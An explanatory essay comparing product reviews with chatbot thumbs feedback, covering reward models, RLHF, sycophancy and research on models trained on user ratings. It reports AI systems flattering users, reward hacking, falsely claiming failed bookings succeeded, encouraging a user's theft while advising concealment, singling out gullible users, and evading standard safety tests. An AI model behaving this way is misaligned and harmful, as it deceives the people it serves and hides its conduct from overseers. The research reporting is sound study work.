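# Where the analogy between consumer ratings and chatbot feedback breaks down

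## How ratings work for products and for chatbots

Online shops and chatbots both ask users for ratings, which turn opinions into numbers that other people act on. A shop invites buyers to score a product, usually from one to five stars, and shows the scores to other shoppers. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers typed questions in conversation. It often has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and its developer collects the clicks.

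Rating exploitation means raising ratings in ways that don't improve, or that lower, the quality the ratings should measure. A seller can collect more stars without selling a better kettle, and a chatbot can collect more thumbs-up ratings without giving better answers. The two cases look alike in this respect, but they differ in what happens to a rating after the user gives it.

### A buyer's review

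When a buyer gives a leaking kettle two stars, the shop publishes the rating next to the product, where it can influence people who have not bought yet. According to *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019), buyers use ratings to decide what to buy and how much to pay, and platforms use them to order search results, so a high score usually brings a seller both visibility and sales. The paper cites work on eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, in which a seller's first negative feedback reduced weekly sales growth from 5% to −8%. The effect is partly due to rating inflation, in which most sellers' scores crowd near the top and a complaint stands out. A reputation market is a market like this, where published ratings steer later buyers and a seller loses sales by disappointing earlier ones.

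A rating does not itself change the kettle. Someone at the firm has to read the reviews, notice the lost sales and decide what to do. She can have the seal redesigned, or she can leave it alone and offer a discount to anyone who writes a review, which may make reviewers feel they owe the firm a good one. Garg and Johari list such discounts among the causes of inflated scores, along with requests for high ratings and fraud.

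### A thumbs-up

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a rash, likes the answer and presses the thumbs-up. No other user sees the rating. The developer stores it with the conversation and may later use it to help change the model, the trained network that writes the answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains a chatbot model. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Training pushes the model to increase a number called the reward signal. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, with different weights, for correctness, helpfulness, safety,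 whether users like the answer, and other such criteria.

People cannot score every response by hand at this scale. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings or preferences, and let its predictions serve as the reward signal. Training a chatbot to produce answers that people, or a reward model fitted to people's judgments, rate highly is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of how Meta trained its character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give a standard formula for fitting the reward model to one such choice:

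$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one she rejected, and $r$ the score from the reward model. Training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is about 0.69 when both answers get the same score and falls to about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score new answers without an annotator.

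None of this requires feedback from users. The annotators are paid and follow written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, argues that annotators' judgments may not match what ordinary users care about. Thumbs feedback, a user's optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer or conversation, is appealing because it comes from the users themselves.

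Han and colleagues trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot using the hearts that users can leave on its answers, a signal similar to a thumbs-up. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. The team built a set of one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and a label of 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart), and added extra examples with hearts to bring their share to a tenth. They used this set to train a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart score. At each step, the model wrote four candidate answers, and the training system selected one for the update. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a heart weight of 0.1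 drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. The helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose.

Silence counts as a zero in this data, which is a strong assumption when 999 messages in 1,000 get no heart. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) states the problem compactly, for the case of a user who copies an answer. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user truly likes the answer and $T$ be 1 if she bothers to act on it. The developer observes only

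$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

and a zero can mean that she disliked the answer or that she liked it and moved on. A product with few reviews has the same gap, but the shop does not normally record each silent buyer as a dissatisfied one.

People still tend to come back to a chatbot they rate well. Han and colleagues found that new users whose thumbs-up ratio was ten percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in their second week, while the same increase in the thumbs-down ratio was associated with 7% lower odds. These findings don't show whether people came back because the answers were right.

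Thumbs can also influence a model without serving as a reward signal. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict thumbs but judged these predictors too easy to exploit as a direct reward. They used them only to help rank candidate answers, then included the best answers in the next round of fine-tuning. Thumbs also inform release decisions. Before launch, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and compares its thumbs, among other measures, with those for the old model. At Meta, the predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten model versions, so Han and colleagues suggest using it, together with other checks, to decide which versions to release.

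Developers can also use implicit feedback, which they infer from what the user does instead of from a rating. One signal Nie and colleagues tried was whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. In coding tools, the signal can be direct enough that no reward model is needed. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified code editor that suggests the next piece of a program. The editor reports a success if the user presses Tab to accept, and a failure if she edits something else or lets ten seconds pass. These reports are the reward. Conversations are harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted feedback from users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification. They found that training on the content of this feedback helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex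 ones.

Once an update goes out, everyone who uses the chatbot gets the new model, including the great majority who never gave feedback. Later shoppers could see the kettle buyer's two-star rating and decide whether to heed the warning. The user with the rash gave later users no information, but her feedback may have slightly changed the answers they get.

### Forging ratings and influencing raters

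Sellers can exploit ratings in two ways. They can forge them, by writing reviews themselves or paying for reviews from people who never used the product. They can also sway the honest ratings of real customers by changing how those customers feel without changing the product, for example by offering a discount for a review or putting a handwritten card in the parcel.

A chatbot normally has only the second route, because it writes the answers but the user presses the button. Its developer has little reason to forge clicks, since nobody outside the company sees them and false ones would spoil its own data. Outsiders can press buttons in bad faith, and Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but those are attacks by other people on the chatbot's training.

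The Meta work shows how the second route operates in a chatbot. Users often left hearts at the close of a warm conversation. When training optimised heavily for hearts, the model began to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which raised the score but helped nobody. Nie and colleagues saw the same pattern with thumbs. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs rewarded flattery. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to press it on the final, concrete answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions that might have made the answer better. The users in these cases were honest, and so far as anyone knows, nobody at Meta set out to fool them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for the score,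 so this sort of exploitation can happen without anyone planning it.

The best-known form is sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with or flatters users when it should correct or question them. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update within days because it was sycophantic.

### What the user can know

How useful an honest rating is depends on what the rater could know when she gave it. Economists classify goods similarly, by when buyers can judge their quality. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. A buyer can check a search quality, such as the style of a dress, before paying. She learns an experience quality only after buying; Nelson's example is the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence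 goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. Car repair is the standard example, because even when the car runs again, the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define a credence good as one where an expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this gap if some operations are unnecessary and only insiders can tell, though doctors' families may also differ from other patients in other ways.

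Buyers have a different defence in each class. A seller gains little by exaggerating a search quality, since the shopper can see the dress. Nelson argues that the buyer's main power against a bad experience good is to stop buying it. That power is weak for a credence good, because an owner who never finds out that the repair was needless has no reason to change garages.

Chatbot answers fall into all three classes. A user who asks for a short program can run it before relying on it to see whether it works, so that quality is near the search end. Whether the program has a security hole is a separate quality, which she may not discover for years. A restaurant tip is an experience good, since she will know by the end of the evening whether it was good. Medical and relationship advice is mostly credence. A rash that fades might have faded anyway, and someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's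 advice never sees how staying would have gone. Answers in this class are not rare, as OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen even a year before. The class also depends on who asks, since a dermatologist can judge the answer about the rash on reading it.

Reading a chatbot's answer may not be enough to judge it, even when the question has a clear right answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered objective questions with a chatbot's help. Participants relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, so readers do catch some errors from the response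 alone. The experiment measured reliance rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but people seem unlikely to consistently rate down answers they were ready to act on.

Consumers also rate credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality they cannot check. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies this idea to the bill for using a language model, which customers may have no way to verify. A chatbot's thumbs-up differs from a product rating in its timing. Someone who buys tuna can eat it before rating it, while someone who asks a chatbot to recommend a restaurant usually rates the answer on reading it, before trying the restaurant.

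### Four differences, and what "worse" means

The comparison between shops and chatbots breaks down in four places:

1. The developer trains the chatbot on its ratings, whereas a kettle stays the same until its maker decides to change it.
2. The chatbot's user typically rates an answer before its consequences arrive, whereas a buyer can use the product first.
3. Nobody rates the chatbot's user in return and no public score attaches to a single answer, so the chatbot case lacks both reciprocity (the influence on a rating of the rated party's power to rate, reward or punish the rater) and a reputation market for answers.
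4. The update cycle, the time from collecting feedback to serving users a model trained on it, can be very short: Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, reports a new version of one of its models every five hours.

Any of these might make rating exploitation worse or milder, which here depends on four quantities. The first is how likely a seller or a training process is to find the exploit. The second is the harm per case, which can be much greater for a patient misled about a symptom than for a buyer who loses the price of a kettle. The third is reach, the number of people who encounter the exploit. Fake reviews of one kettle affect the people shopping for that kettle, while OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025, all of them starting from the same default personality. The fourth is duration, the time from the exploit's first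 appearance until somebody removes it.

A difference between consumer ratings and chatbot feedback makes exploitation worse if it raises at least one of these quantities and lowers none, and milder if it lowers at least one and raises none. If it raises one and lowers another, the net effect depends on the size of each change. Fast updates are the obvious candidate for this mixed case, because a developer who can release a flattering model in an afternoon can also withdraw it just as quickly.

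## Three answers to whether chatbots make rating exploitation worse

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between the exploitation of product ratings and the exploitation of chatbot feedback. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) probably comes closest. It applies one model of reputation to chatbots and to rival news media, but not to product reviews. The case for each answer therefore has to draw on research about either product ratings or chatbot feedback. Researchers whose work supplies a premise don't necessarily endorse the conclusion, and most of them were writing about something narrower.

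### Worse: training finds what sellers would miss or refuse

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Training makes an answer more likely if it raises the rating, whatever the reason.
2. Some users rate false or harmful answers highly.
3. An answer can itself bring about such a rating, because the user gives it before she knows the outcome.
4. A seller gives up a trick that costs too much, risks discovery or troubles her conscience. Training has no such stopping point unless the developer builds one in.

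It follows that training on ratings will find more exploits than sellers do, and that each one will reach everybody who uses the chatbot.

A seller who wants fake reviews has to think of the idea, pay for the reviews and risk losing her account. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) classes fake reviews and rebates for reviews as strategic actions of sellers, meaning somebody decided on them. Chatbot training can exploit ratings without anyone deciding to do so. If a few answers happen to be more flattering and score better, training makes flattery more common, and the next round starts from there. This adds no expense for the developer, who was already paying for the update.

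Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that systems trained to maximise a signal are "inherently incentivized to influence the source of that signal". The incentive exists whenever answers that influence the user earn more reward, even without any intent to deceive. Williams and colleagues blame imperfect feedback rather than any particular training method, and expect stronger methods to make manipulation more effective. They give four reasons why feedback goes wrong: users like to hear that they are right, they react to the short term, they can't see everything the chatbot did (such as a booking that failed behind the scenes), and a few rate in bad faith to steer the model.

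A gameable user is one from whom a chatbot can get a good rating by harmful or deceptive means. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of such users is enough for exploitation to occur, since a model can identify them from clues in the conversation and treat them differently from everyone else. Their experiments support this, though only with simulated users. A kettle, by contrast, is the same for every buyer. Paid annotators are harder to exploit than gameable users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can only use tricks that work on average. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, as is always the case with thumbs feedback.

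How far training goes depends on what the raters reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in a model's behaviour from its starting behaviour and its reward. In the simplest case, the model endorses a user's false belief in a share $p$ of its answers before training. All the agreeing answers get one score, and all the correcting answers get another that is $\Delta$ points lower. The result then gives the share after training as

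$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, a model that agreed half the time ends up agreeing 73% of the time, while a model that agreed 1% of the time only reaches 2.7%. At $\beta = 3$ the figures are 95% and 17%. A model that already knows the answer and rarely defers to the user is therefore fairly safe under light training, but less so under heavy training.

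If $\Delta$ is zero, sycophancy doesn't change, and if corrections score higher, it falls. Shapira and colleagues stress that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one. The pessimist's argument therefore depends on users rewarding wrong answers, and it fails where they reliably reward correct ones.

The timing of the rating gives one reason to expect such users. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the value that a user foresees from the value that she finds in hindsight. In simplified notation, the first is

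$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, $U(s)$ is how well things would go for her in it, $z$ is her state of mind after reading the answer, and $b$ is what she then believes. The answer influences $z$, so it can raise her expectations without improving her prospects.

Suppose she needs a gluten-free menu, and the chance that a restaurant has one is 40%. She values a suitable meal at 1 and an unsuitable one at −1. If the chatbot answers accurately, her expected value is −0.2, and she looks elsewhere. If a confident "yes" leaves her 90% sure, her expected value rises to 0.8, though the actual chance is still 40%. If she presses the thumbs-up now, she rewards the false confidence. A hindsight rating, given after she learns how the advice turned out, would depend on whether the restaurant had the menu she needed.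 Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback removes the incentive to distort her expectations.

OpenAI conceded part of the timing premise in its first statement on the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The argument has a gap on the product side. Williams and colleagues point out that recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show each user, are trained under similar incentives to maximise satisfaction. Many shops use these systems to sell goods that stay the same, so the contrast may be between the goods and systems that learn, rather than between shops and chatbots.

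### Milder: one developer controls the whole loop

The optimistic argument relies mainly on the developer's control over the chatbot. The developer runs every step from collecting the ratings to serving the model, so when an exploit appears, it has the relevant records and can act on them without anyone else's cooperation. A marketplace has less control because it hosts many sellers who hide what they are doing from it.

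Control lets the developer use ratings without relying on them. In its account of what went wrong with GPT‑4o, OpenAI still called thumbs data "often useful", on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Other reward signals can then keep an exploit from raising the total score. With the weights from Meta's experiment with hearts (0.7 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts), and leaving safety aside, a flattering phrase that adds one point to the heart score raises the total only if it lowers the helpfulness score by less than 0.14 points. With a heart weight of 0.3, the limit is 0.43, so flattery can reduce helpfulness more and still raise the total.

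This protection works only if the damage lowers the helpfulness score and that score keeps enough weight. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check until several changes, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened its influence. An optimist can see this as a fault in the mix of signals that OpenAI could correct, but a pessimist can reply that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

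The developer can also change how it asks for feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as mechanism design, the study of how rules affect what people choose to report. It mentions payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can elicit honest opinions when nobody can immediately observe the truth. These would suit paid annotators better than unpaid users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After the GPT‑4o episode, OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

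If all this fails, the developer can withdraw the model for everyone at once, whereas a kettle maker who discovers a fault has to recall each kettle from its owner. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the effects of advice people have already followed, but it stops the model from giving more.

Chatbot users also don't have to fear a bad rating in return, so their thumbs-down should be more candid. In markets where buyers and sellers rate each other, a buyer may hold back a complaint because the seller can respond with one about the buyer. Garg and Johari describe eBay's 2007 switch to one-sided feedback, in which only buyers rate sellers, as one of several attempts to reduce this pressure.

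In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, engineers at Cursor, add that they think reward hacking is "harder for the model to get away with" when the reward comes from real use. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what it should measure. They accept that real use also makes it a bigger risk, because the model can learn to exploit every step from collecting data to computing the reward. But in a simulated environment, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and object when it doesn't work, so each hack in effect produces a bug report.

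If these premises are right, a developer receives candid complaints, can outweigh a bad signal and can remove a bad model everywhere. Exploits should therefore end sooner and do less harm than in a marketplace.

Jackson and colleagues attach a condition to the Cursor claim: raising the reward gives a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". In rating exploitation, the reward doesn't capture this. A programmer will complain if the code won't run, but a user who enjoyed bad advice about her marriage won't complain, and her satisfaction counts as evidence that the model improved.

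Developers also need a motive to use their control. A developer that removes flattery lowers its own ratings, while a marketplace that deletes fake reviews acts against its sellers. Williams and colleagues observe that optimising for user satisfaction fits developers' commercial interests. Developers may still remove exploits, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update, but the optimistic argument depends on their being willing to give up some approval.

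### Different in kind: from forged ratings to influenced raters

The cases of the programmer and the unhappily married user suggest there may be no single answer to whether chatbots make rating exploitation worse or milder. On this view, exploitation has shifted from forging ratings to influencing the people who give them. Remedies for forgery do little to stop this influence, and the harm it does depends on whether the user can check the chatbot's answer.

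A shop can delete a review if it finds that the reviewer never bought the product. No similar check can identify a sincere thumbs-up for a wrong answer, because the user is real and the conversation took place.

Shoppers can also guard against fake ratings by discounting scores that look too good. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a theoretical paper on manipulated ratings, cites a model by Glazer, Herrera and Perry in which fake reviews slow rational consumers' learning but never stop it. A reward model doesn't discount a suspicious thumbs-up unless its developer has provided for that.

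Several papers support the premise about checking. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) names financial, medical and legal services as prominent credence goods and notes that language models already provide some of them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) adds that verifiability can, in theory, solve the problem in such markets. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction within training. If a proof checker or a set of software tests rewards wrong answers, somebody can fix the fault in the checker, but when the reward comes from people's preferences, the bias accurately reflects what those people favoured.

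Hörner and Onuchic show how much the rater's own knowledge can matter. In their basic model, a judge has to choose between an expert, who knows the truth, and a quack, who knows nothing. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, every value being equally likely, and the judge has her own estimate, which is off by at most $\bar{\varepsilon}$. In the equilibrium that serves her best, the expert tells the truth and the quack's claims are spread over the whole range. She exposes the quack whenever his claim lies further from her estimate than her error allows. If both claims pass, she can do no better than chance. These assumptions imply that she picks the quack with probability

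$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{\varepsilon} - \tfrac{\bar{\varepsilon}^2}{3}\right)$$

which is about 5% when $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1 and 33% when it is 1. The same two speakers are nearly harmless to a well-informed judge and fool a poorly informed one a third of the time. And this judge reasons perfectly and sees two answers side by side. A user with a thumbs button typically sees one.

Users may not check a chatbot's answer even when they could. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit users' accounts of legal advice from AI. A minority described comparing several models, and some asked other users before acting, but far more accounts mentioned no check at all. People may check without saying so in a post, so this is weak evidence about how many do, but it gives little reason to assume that users check the answers they can.

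Sellers influence sincere raters too, so the methods overlap and "different in kind" is too strong a description of them. The view is more useful for its prediction that the same training on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should do little harm where users test the answers and much more where they can't, however well the developer runs the rest of the process.

### Five points in dispute

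The three views disagree on five points that evidence could help to settle:

1. The optimiser: does training on ratings find exploits that a human seller would miss, reject or find too expensive?
2. Rater error: how often do people give the better rating to the worse answer, and on which kinds of question?
3. Timing: how much would ratings change if users gave them after learning the outcome?
4. Reputation: does the chatbot's user gain more from being free of retaliation than she loses by having no public record of past answers to consult?
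5. Speed: do fast updates let developers remove exploits sooner than training produces new ones?

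## When the rated party is trained on the ratings

A seller who thinks about buying fake reviews can work out whether they would pay. Suppose they would bring in an extra profit of $g$ and cost $c$, and that with probability $q$ the marketplace or a regulator catches her and she loses $F$ in fines and sales. If she cares only about money, she buys the reviews when

$$g > c + qF$$

Below that threshold, a slightly larger gain does not change the seller's behavior. A marketplace can deter cheating by checking more reviews, which raises $q$, or by closing the accounts of cheats, which raises $F$. Many sellers also have scruples, which raise the threshold further.

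Training a chatbot on ratings involves no such decision. The law can still threaten the developer, but the developer may not know there is anything to stop.

### How a small advantage in ratings grows

The standard recipe does include one cost. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, mainly to keep the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. For a single prompt, training then looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

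$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from answer $b$ to answer $a$ gains nothing. The difference in reward between any two answers therefore equals the difference in what the penalty charges for them:

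$$r(a) - r(b) = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right]$$

This holds for every pair of answers only if

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive their formula for sycophancy from this result, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$ as the pressure toward high scores. (Many other papers use $\beta$ for the penalty weight itself.)

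Suppose the model gives an honest answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1. Users who see the honest answer rate it 0.70 on average, and those who see the flattering one rate it 0.80. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$, and its share rises from 10% to about 23%. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$, and the share rises to about 94%.

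The average rating moves much less, from 0.71 to 0.72 under light training or 0.79 under heavy training. A developer who watched only that number would see a modest improvement while flattery rose from one answer in ten to more than nine in ten.

There is no threshold here like the seller's. Even if the flattering answer scored only 0.01 higher, its share would still rise a little, to 10.9% with $\lambda = 0.1$. Unlike a fine for cheating, the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities move, so the same shift toward an equally rare honest answer would incur the same penalty.

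The effect also builds up over repeated training. If the developer starts each round from the latest model and measures the penalty from that model, the factors multiply. Five light rounds with $\lambda = 0.1$ take the flattering share to the same 94% as one heavy round with $\lambda = 0.02$.

### What the example leaves out

The formula describes a perfect optimiser with a perfect record of what people prefer. Real developers fit a reward model to a limited number of ratings and stop training early. Training also can't reinforce an answer the model never writes, so it will probably never reinforce an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a billion.

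The example also gives every flattering answer the same score. Shapira and colleagues point out that heavy training depends more on the highest scores in each group than on the average. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers score only 0.60 and the tenth scores 1.00. Flattery then averages 0.64, below the 0.70 for honesty. Under very light training ($\lambda = 1$), its share falls slightly, to 9.5%. Under heavier training ($\lambda = 0.1$), it rises to 21%, because the few flattering answers that score 1.00 outweigh the many that score 0.60. Heavy training can therefore increase flattery even when users prefer honesty on average.

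Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism with a simpler form of selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and only the one with the highest reward is kept. If flattery always scored higher in the example above, keeping one of four answers would raise its share from 10% to 34%, and keeping one of sixteen would raise it to 81%. The test prompts hinted at a wrong answer, and on roughly 30–40% of them, public reward models gave answers that agreed with the hint a higher average score than answers that corrected it. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on those prompts and fell on the rest, as predicted.

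Sellers can end up in the chatbot's position if they hand the sales pitch to a trained model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3%, but deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. A shopkeeper who uses such a model can deceive customers without ever deciding to. The important difference between shops and chatbots is whether a person chooses the exploits or training selects them, and that difference may shrink as shops adopt trained models.

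### Training on simulated users

Experiments by Williams and colleagues in 2024 show how far this selection can go when the ratings are bad enough. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, updated the model on both, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

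There were four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations between them:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | Encouraged the wish and left out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claimed success, or talked the user out of booking |
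| Action advice | A harmful action that felt good at first | Played down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agreed strongly with even extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well apart from some of its advice on harmful actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about selling medication from the pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

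In these runs every simulated user was gameable. Williams and colleagues considered that unrealistic for therapy talk, where many people would value a difficult truth, so they mixed gameable users with others who gave harmful encouragement low ratings. Each user came with a short profile, like the notes some chatbots keep from earlier conversations, and the profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

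A little arithmetic shows why the profile matters. Let $q$ be the probability, judging from everything in the conversation, that this user is gameable. If a harmful reply gains $a$ rating points with a gameable user and loses $b$ with anyone else, it raises the expected rating only when

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b$$

When manipulating a gameable user gains as much reward as trying it on another user loses, manipulation raises the expected reward only if $q$, the probability that the user is gameable, exceeds one half. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A line in a stored profile can be a strong enough clue, but a vague hint is too weak.

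The model can learn to target gameable users even when the line in their profile doesn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had only the rest of the conversation to go on. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Having less information made its targeting less accurate, so it also gave harmful replies to some people who would have rated honest advice well.

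Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into each round, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. That probably does less damage than a false confirmation, but it is harder to notice.

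Standard tests were poor at revealing this. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and models trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. A shop inspector can learn something about all the kettles by buying one, but a tester who talks to this model as an ordinary customer will see only how it treats ordinary customers. The model's written reasoning, when the researchers asked for it, also helped little, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

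These results show that such behaviour can emerge, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers wrote the gameable users' preferences themselves, and their booking tool failed every time. Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with real and simulated users and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots, which were in turn more sycophantic than the real users. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority of real users who rate badly would be enough to produce the behaviour. This is a fair point, but those users would also have to be recognisable to the chatbot.

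### Singling out a rater

A manufacturer ships the same kettle to gullible and sceptical buyers. A defect that pleased one buyer in fifty and annoyed the rest would lose more good ratings than it gained, so only exploits that work on buyers in general are worth building in. The seller can vary what surrounds the kettle, such as the price, the advertisement or the card in the parcel, but not the kettle itself.

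A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so the answer can vary with the person who will rate it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalization but concedes that a model that knows a user's values and weaknesses can choose the argument most likely to work on her, whereas traditional advertising has to appeal broadly. The contrast with commerce in general is less sharp than the paper suggests, because online advertisers already target narrow groups and good salesmen have always sized up their customers. It is sharp for product ratings, because buyers review the product rather than the sales pitch.

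Many chatbots now add a profile of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new question. To test the effect, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented person and meant to draw undue agreement. A grading model flagged replies that failed to challenge a claim in need of correction. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the same person before the message raised the rate of such replies by about 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from the information about the user, not from the extra text.

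All 14 models shifted in the same direction, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect weakened when more text separated the profile from the message. With about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of technical conversation between them, the rate was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise links stored profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, and information about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1.

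Models can adjust to a user without having a profile of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote some messages to sound closed to disagreement and others to sound open to it. The 14 models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user sounded closed, compared with 14% when the user sounded open. This is worrying because people who resist correction are also the most likely to give it a thumbs-down. The study shows that current models can treat raters differently, but not that ratings taught them to. They may have learned the habit from ordinary human writing, in which people often avoid arguing with someone who won't listen.

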